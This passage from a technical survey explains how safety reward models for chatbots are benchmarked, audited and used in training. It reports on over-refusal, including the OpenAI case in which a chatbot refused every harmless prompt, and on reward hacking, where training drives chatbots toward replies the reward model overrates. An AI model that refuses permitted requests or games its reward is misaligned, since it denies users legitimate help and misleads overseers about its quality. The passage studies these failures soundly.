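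*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for over-refusal with 157 prompts from XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless. For each, the chosen response is a useful answer from GPT-4o, and the rejected one is a refusal GPT-4o wrote when told to be excessively cautious. For another 284 prompts that are harmful, the chosen response is a GPT-4o refusal and the rejected one comes from a version of Llama 3.1 without safety restrictions. The harmlessness-only models were right on 97.4% of the harmful prompts and 11.6% of the harmless ones, while the jointly trained models were right on 84.0% and 57.8%.

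RM-Bench also measures how much a model's scores depend on style. Every response comes in three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and lists. Comparing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine results. The comparisons are hardest when the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gives a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer version that is also wrong. Across chat, code, mathematics and safety, even leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy on the hardest comparisons. For a safety model, these comparisons can test whether it scores a curt refusal above a long, well-organised set of harmful instructions.

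A fourth benchmark, RMB, draws on real conversations with chatbots. According to Malik and colleagues, a language model judges which of the benchmark's responses are better. This allows a wide range of prompts, but if the judge tends to refuse too often, reward models with the same tendency will score higher.

Researchers still use these tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which evaluates language models as judges, uses RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The number of prompts of each kind matters when comparing results.

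| Benchmark | Refusal required | Answer required | Accuracy if a model always prefers the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 490 | 250 | 66% (79% as published) |
| RewardBench 2 | 450 | 0 | 100% |
| RM-Bench | 284 | 157 | 64% |

### Whether scores survive changes in wording

A user might misspell a word, add irrelevant details or write in another language. None of this should change which response is safer, but it can change a reward model's scores. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test for this effect and apply it to ten kinds of change, some to the user's prompt and others to the style of the response.

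The test uses the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 points higher on the original prompt, but only 0.5 points higher after someone adds typing errors. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy is the same. But the probability has fallen from 0.88 to 0.62, and a slightly larger change might have reversed the order.

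For each pair i, the drop is ΔMᵢ = Mᵢ − Mᵢ′, where Mᵢ is the probability before the change and Mᵢ′ the probability after it. Zang and colleagues divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size:

e = mean(ΔM) / sd(ΔM)

A permutation test checks whether the drop could be due to chance by randomly flipping the signs of the individual drops many times. If the change in wording had no systematic effect, a rise would be as likely as a fall, and the real average would look like the averages after flipping. A correction for multiple tests limits the share of false alarms across the ten kinds of change.

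A model fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size is above a limit that the developer sets. The second condition is necessary because a large dataset can make a trivial drop significant. For example, an average drop of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an effect size of 0.05. With 10,000 pairs, the t statistic would be 5, which is highly significant, but few developers would worry about such a small drop. Zang and colleagues offer no default limit. They also first define the limit as a drop in probability but then compare it with the effect size, which is in standard deviations, so a developer has to choose one unit and use it throughout.

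Their audits of open reward models found weaknesses that did not show up in ordinary accuracy. However, the method can understate changes in scores because the logistic function flattens out when score differences are large. If the difference between two responses' scores falls from 8 points to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. A model with inflated scores can therefore appear more stable than it is. Checking the raw score differences as well would reveal this.

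Consistency is also no evidence that a reward model's preferences are good. A model that prefers refusals on every prompt will probably still prefer them when the prompts contain spelling mistakes, so it could pass the whole audit.

### A practical order of tests

Someone deciding whether to trust a safety reward model can begin with the cheapest tests and stop if it fails.

1. Start with refusal-required pairs, such as those from XSTest and Do Not Answer. A model that often prefers harmful answers is unsuitable however well it does elsewhere. With 200 pairs and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 points, which is precise enough to find serious failures.

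2. Test a similar number of answer-required pairs, and report the result separately. If a single figure is necessary, the plain average of the two accuracies gives 50% to a model that always prefers refusals. For the harmlessness-only models it is 52%, and for the jointly trained ones 75%.

3. Collect responses from current chatbots, including the one that the reward model will score, and have people label them. The benchmark responses came from models of 2025 or earlier, and mostly contrast a clear refusal with a clear answer. Newer chatbots often do something in between, such as explaining a risk while leaving out the dangerous details. The responses should come from several developers' chatbots, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they started from.

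4. Reword the prompts and reformat the responses from the first three tests. Someone should check a sample by hand, since a small change can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, and then the right choice changes too.

Anthropic Harmless can still serve as a check that training worked. These four tests cover prompts and responses that it largely leaves out.

### Whether a second model can make up for it

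Even when a second reward model scores helpfulness, a safety model still has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. That is part of scoring safety, and the helpfulness model may be no better at it. Meta trained separate models because the two goals sometimes conflict. With two models, a preference for refusals in one could balance a preference for answers in the other, and the safety model doesn't need to measure much of what makes a response helpful, such as which of two harmless recipes is better.

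Suppose a user asks one question about killing an enemy in a video game and another about killing a neighbour. For both, the safety model scores the refusal 5 points above the answer, and the helpfulness model scores the answer 3 points above the refusal. With weights of 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, the answer wins both times, by 2.1 to 1.5. With equal weights, the refusal wins both times. No choice of weights gives the right result for both questions, because neither model distinguishes between them.

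Real models might do better than this if the safety model's preference for refusing is much stronger on dangerous requests. The published accuracies don't show how strong the preference is, because they count only which response scored higher. A developer can check by comparing the score gaps on safe and unsafe XSTest prompts. The accuracies alone are discouraging, since the harmlessness-only and helpfulness-only models each made nearly the same choice on both kinds of prompt.

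A fixed safety threshold can worsen this problem. If the system rejects every response with a low safety score, it can reject a good answer to an alarming but harmless question, however high the answer's helpfulness score. The answer about Ponzi schemes scored 0.21 for safety, just above Meta's threshold of 0.15. A safety model that gave answers on such topics slightly lower scores would have put it below the threshold.

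A safety model works better alongside another reward model if it scores only responses to dangerous prompts, as in Meta's 2025 system. Its preference for refusals then does little harm. But the system has to sort the prompts first, and a sorter that reacts to alarming words will send the video game question to the safety model. The developer should run the pairs that require an answer through the complete system, including the sorter, the weights and any threshold.

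## Using the score in place of human safety judgements

Developers average safety scores to compare chatbots, use a threshold to flag individual unsafe replies, and train chatbots to score higher. Comparing averages is fair only if the scores don't systematically favour one chatbot over another. A threshold works only if a given score indicates the same level of safety on every prompt. For training, the reward model has to keep ranking replies correctly as the chatbot starts to produce kinds of reply that weren't in the reward model's training data. Pairwise accuracy on existing replies doesn't directly test any of these requirements.

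### Comparing chatbots by their average score

The binary ranking loss lets all the scores on a prompt shift up or down together, so an average over many prompts includes these arbitrary shifts. The shifts cancel when comparing two chatbots that answered the same prompts, but if the prompts differ, one chatbot can get a higher average just because the scores on its prompts were shifted up more.

Even when two chatbots answer the same prompts, one large score difference can decide which has the higher average. Suppose chatbot A scores 1 point higher than chatbot B on nine prompts and 12 points lower on a tenth. B has the higher average, although A scored higher on nine of the ten prompts. That ranking might be right if A's tenth reply was dangerous, but the size of a score difference doesn't measure the severity of harm. Human ratings of the same replies can show whether the averages reflect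 safety.

Touvron and colleagues checked the scores from Meta's two reward models against human ratings. Three annotators rated each reply on a seven-point scale, and the researchers plotted the average score against the rating. They judged both models well calibrated overall and concluded that they could use the scores for single replies, even though they had trained the models on pairs. The auxiliary safety loss may have helped the safety model, but the helpfulness model passed the same check without it. Scores from a ranking loss can therefore be comparable across prompts in practice, although the loss doesn't guarantee it. The result covers only Meta's models and prompts, and a plot of averages can look orderly even when scores for individual replies are unreliable.

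Meta used reward model scores to choose among versions of Llama 2-Chat and had human raters evaluate the major ones. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge when comparing Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, because their own reward models might favour a chatbot trained on those models' scores. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller when GPT-4 judged, but its win rate stayed above 60%.

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's safety model more informatively. They used it to judge five chatbots on 752 prompts of their own and on the 2,312 prompts in the Anthropic Harmless test split, counting a reply as unsafe if it scored below 0.5. Human annotators also flagged unsafe replies to both sets of prompts.

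| Chatbot | Own prompts, humans (%) | Own prompts, reward model (%) | Anthropic prompts, humans (%) | Anthropic prompts, reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, no safety training | 17.2 | 31.4 | 12.1 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA 65B, after safety training | 8.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| ChatGPT | 5.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

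The reward model and the annotators ranked the chatbots in the same order on both sets. This agreement shows that the reward model can separate a chatbot with no safety training from one with a lot. It is weaker evidence that the reward model can rank chatbots that are similarly safe, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 differ by only one or two replies out of 752.

The percentages themselves are less trustworthy. On the first set of prompts, the reward model flagged nearly twice as many replies as the annotators did for the worst chatbot, and half as many for the best. The worst chatbot was 15 times as likely as the best to give an unsafe reply by the reward model's count, but 4 times as likely by the annotators' count. The reward model also overstated the benefit of safety training, with an 85% drop in unsafe replies compared with 54% in the annotators' judgements.

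Ge and colleagues used the same reward model to select their training data, so their chatbot may have learned to exploit its mistakes. But the reward model also flagged fewer of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's replies than the annotators did, and neither of those chatbots was trained with it. On the Anthropic prompts, it flagged more of the trained chatbot's replies than the annotators did. Exploitation is therefore hard to establish from these figures.

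Other automated judges also produce different rates of unsafe replies. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, to evaluate replies to Anthropic's red-teaming prompts. For the plain version of Llama 2 7B, one flagged 32.5% of replies and the other 56.6%. When a more compute-intensive training method replaced a standard one, the share of replies flagged as unsafe fell from 17.5% to 6.9% with Llama Guard 2, but only from 29.5% to 26.6% with MD-Judge.

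### What an accuracy of 72.5% supports

Besides counting sudden drops, Zhang and colleagues averaged their reward model's scores at each turn of their five-turn attacks on six chatbots. The attacks on each chatbot began with the same 2,000 questions, so the offsets cancel when comparing first-turn averages. After that, the attacking model adapted its messages to each chatbot's replies, so the offsets could differ. The average fell at every turn for four of the chatbots, but changing offsets could explain part of the fall.

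The model's 72.5% accuracy on Anthropic Harmless shows that it usually agrees with Anthropic's crowdworkers about which of two replies to the same conversation is less harmful, including in conversations of several turns. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this accuracy that the model's scores could indicate a chatbot's safety over several turns. But the accuracy doesn't show that scores from different turns are comparable, or that a fall of 6 points, one of the thresholds they used, takes a reply from safe to unsafe. A reply that scores 12 and one that scores 6 could both be harmless. Scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points for the chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

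The accuracy better supports another of their measurements, the win rate. After retraining Zephyr for safety, they ran the old and new versions on 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, and the new version scored higher on 80.5% of them. This win rate depends only on the order of two replies to the same prompt, which is what pairwise accuracy tests. The differences in average score are harder to interpret. The new version led by 6.2 points on BeaverTails and 14.6 on AdvBench, but without human ratings it is unclear how much less harm either gap represents.

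### Flagging unsafe replies with a threshold

Meta treated a safety score below 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sign that a reply was unsafe. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies flagged by this threshold were unsafe (precision), and it caught 55% of all unsafe replies (recall).

Suppose a filter with 55% recall and 89% precision checks 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. It catches 55 of the unsafe replies and misses 45. It also flags about 7 safe replies, because only 89% of the roughly 62 replies it flags are unsafe.

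But precision holds only at the original share of unsafe replies. It falls when that share is lower, because the filter has fewer unsafe replies to catch and more safe ones to flag by mistake. Unsafe replies probably made up much more than 10% of Meta's test set, since the mix of pairs in Meta's safety data implies that 44% of the replies in that data were unsafe. If the test set had the same share, the threshold flagged about 5.3% of the safe replies. The table shows the results of applying that false-alarm rate and the 55% recall to 1,000 replies with different shares of unsafe ones.

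| Unsafe replies | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 242 | 198 | 30 | 89% |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 48 | 53% |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 52 | 17% |

With 100 unsafe replies, the filter would then raise 48 false alarms instead of 7. With 20 unsafe replies, about five in six of the flagged replies would be safe. The real numbers could be better, because safe replies to everyday questions may be easier to recognise than safe replies to attacks. A developer can find out by labelling a sample of replies from the system where the filter will run, including some that the filter didn't flag, which are needed to estimate recall.

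Raising the threshold catches more unsafe replies but also causes more false alarms. With the auxiliary safety loss, a threshold of 0.5 caught 90% of unsafe replies, but the number of false alarms was not reported. A filter that blocks replies outright needs high precision, or users will lose many good answers. If the filter sends replies to human reviewers instead, more false alarms are acceptable in order to miss fewer unsafe replies.

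### Training against the score

During reinforcement learning, Meta used the 0.15 threshold to decide which of its two reward models would score a reply. The researchers had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe replies. If R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, the combined reward R_c is

R_c = R_s if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s < 0.15

R_c = R_h otherwise

The answer about Ponzi schemes would receive a reward of 0.21, its safety score, on a tagged prompt and 0.98, its helpfulness score, on an untagged one. If its safety score were 0.14, its reward on the untagged prompt would drop from 0.98 to 0.14.

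Tagged prompts always receive the safety score, so the quality of the tags matters at least as much as the threshold, which affects only untagged prompts. Most replies to untagged prompts are presumably safe, so precision there is likely to be well below 89%. A false alarm gives a good answer a very low reward, which teaches the chatbot to avoid such answers, while an unsafe reply that is missed keeps its helpfulness score, which may be high.

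Touvron and colleagues converted the combined reward back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, then subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot:

R = whiten(logit(R_c)) − β · D_KL(policy ‖ policy₀)

Here "logit" is the inverse of the logistic function, and "whiten" normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta set β to 0.01 for the two smaller chatbots and 0.005 for the two larger ones. At 0.01, a reward one standard deviation above average cancels the penalty for a divergence of 100. In a 250-token reply, this is as if the trained chatbot made each token about 1.5 times as probable as the original did. The penalty allows large changes, so Meta also used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training.

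Touvron and colleagues tested the effect of safety data by tuning six versions of the chatbot. All six used about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus a share of about 100,000 safety examples that ranged from none to all. As the safety data grew, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, but the chatbot also refused more harmless requests, a drawback the average scores didn't reveal. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The experiment varied the tuning data as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the over-refusal came from the reward model.

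### Over-optimisation

Training reinforces outputs that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising after the quality it is supposed to measure has stopped improving or started to fall. Researchers also call this reward hacking.

When a developer selects replies by an imperfect score, the selected replies are on average worse than their scores suggest. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Replies that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, only 2 points above the mean in true quality. Higher-scoring replies are still better on average in this case. True quality starts to fall when training leads the chatbot to kinds of reply that the reward model consistently scores too high. Those replies may have been too rare in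 the comparison data for anyone to notice the error.

A chatbot that refuses indiscriminately can still get a perfect safety score. While preparing a comparison for *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a small set of human safety comparisons, then trained a chatbot against it. The chatbot had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

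The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but in them refusals served as good examples three times as often as bad examples. Annotators had been told to collect varied replies, but not how many harmless prompts should include a refusal as a bad example. The resulting reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues added a refusal as a bad example to every harmless prompt and trained again. The new chatbot no longer refused everything, but in a human evaluation it still refused 15% of harmless prompts.

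A second reward model can help detect over-optimisation, as in Anthropic's experiment with split data. Touvron and colleagues used one trained on varied public datasets and found that its scores did not diverge from those of their own models. They suggested that regularly updating the reward models with new comparisons may have helped. But a second model may not reveal the problem if it has the same bias, and many public safety datasets could produce the same preference for refusals.

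### Which ranking errors harm training

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that errors have very different effects on training. They study policy gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for chatbots. In their simplest setting, the training pressure on a reply is

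pressure on y = π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the chatbot's current probability of giving reply y, and the average covers all its replies to that prompt. Training favours replies with above-average scores, but it favours common ones much more strongly than rare ones.

Suppose a chatbot responds to a worrying question with a curt refusal 30% of the time, a careful and useful reply 1% of the time, and something bad the rest of the time. The curt refusal scores 0.8, the careful reply 1 and the bad replies −1, so the average score is −0.44. Training pushes the chatbot towards a reply in proportion to the reply's probability multiplied by how far its score is above the average. This is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the curt refusal and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the careful reply. Training therefore pushes the chatbot about 26 times as hard towards the curt refusal as towards the careful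 reply, even though the scores rank all the replies correctly.

If the reward model wrongly gave the curt refusal −1, training would reinforce only the careful reply. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error. They prove that when the best reply is rare enough, a common but mediocre reply can delay training arbitrarily long, and that underrating the mediocre reply avoids the delay.

A wrong score usually does little damage if it is below the average for the chatbot's replies, because training won't favour that reply, or if the chatbot almost never gives the reply. Errors are harmful when a bad reply scores higher than the best one, which can cause reward hacking, or when a common bad reply gets a middling score, since the chatbot can get stuck giving that reply. The proofs show how this can happen in a simplified chatbot with a single prompt and exact gradients, but they don't predict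 how often it happens.

The paper turns this analysis into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. For each pair, the condition for success is

r(x, y_r) < max{r(x, y_c), V(x)}

where V(x) is the reward model's average score for the chatbot's own replies to the prompt. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measure also counts the pair as correct if the rejected reply scores below the chatbot's average. If that average is 3, the chosen reply scores 1 and the rejected one 2, ordinary accuracy counts an error and harm-aware accuracy doesn't. The same reward model can therefore have different harm-aware accuracies for different chatbots.

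To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. With 13 reward models, it would have to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. Picking the most accurate reward model by either measure therefore gives a developer little assurance of getting the best chatbot. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted the outcome much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2.

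These experiments used general prompts, and harm-aware accuracy has a drawback for safety. It counts a pair as correct when both replies score below average, even if the chosen reply is an excellent refusal that the chatbot seldom gives and that training won't reinforce because of its low score. Shang and colleagues acknowledge in their theory that underrating the best reply can do harm, but the measure doesn't show when this happens. An average improvement in reward can also hide a few dangerous replies.

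### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues' alternative replaces most of the human safety comparisons with written rules. Policy-makers first decide which requests call for a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for example, when someone mentions self-harm) or a full answer. The researchers then break good behaviour down into simple statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true of a reply, and the system adds a weighted sum of these to an ordinary helpfulness score:

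R_total = R_RM + Σ w_i · φ_i

To set the weights w_i, a language model wrote four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. The rules determine which replies should rank higher, and the loss for each pair is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

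This loss reaches zero once the better reply leads by 1 point, whereas the binary ranking loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes minutes on a laptop. The method needed human labels for 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

The table gives the results of a blind evaluation by members of the research team. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

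| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained with rules clearly beat the one trained on human comparisons on F1, but it led the one trained on helpfulness data alone by only 1.3 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. That second gap is clearer on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, where Llama Guard 2 flagged 14.3% of replies from the helpfulness-only chatbot, 4.8% from the one trained with rules and 1.2% from the one trained on human comparisons. The rules reduced over-refusal compared with human comparisons, but led to more unsafe replies. F1 gives safety and avoiding over-refusal equal weight, so a developer who considers an unsafe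 reply much worse than an unnecessary refusal could reasonably prefer the human comparisons.

The two methods also work together. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on human comparisons, the share of harmless prompts that a medium-sized chatbot refused fell by 16 percentage points.

Rules are easier to correct than preference data. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators judging replies to self-harm messages favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere. Fixing this in preference data can mean collecting new labels, whereas a developer using rules can change a statement or its weight and retrain the chatbot.

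But the method depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, and chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. The system also has to sort the prompts before it can apply the right rules, and human labels agreed with its labels on only 85% of the prompts it had sorted as calling for an answer. Rules work best for behaviour that people can describe in simple statements, so Mu and colleagues kept the ordinary reward model for qualities such as an answer's overall usefulness.

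In 2026, Jiang and colleagues described a configurable reward model that takes written rules further, since its policy can be changed without refitting weights. However, deleting a rule from the model's input only partly removed the rule's effect. In OpenAI's system, deleting a statement completely removes its contribution to the reward, although the helpfulness model's own preferences may still affect the result.
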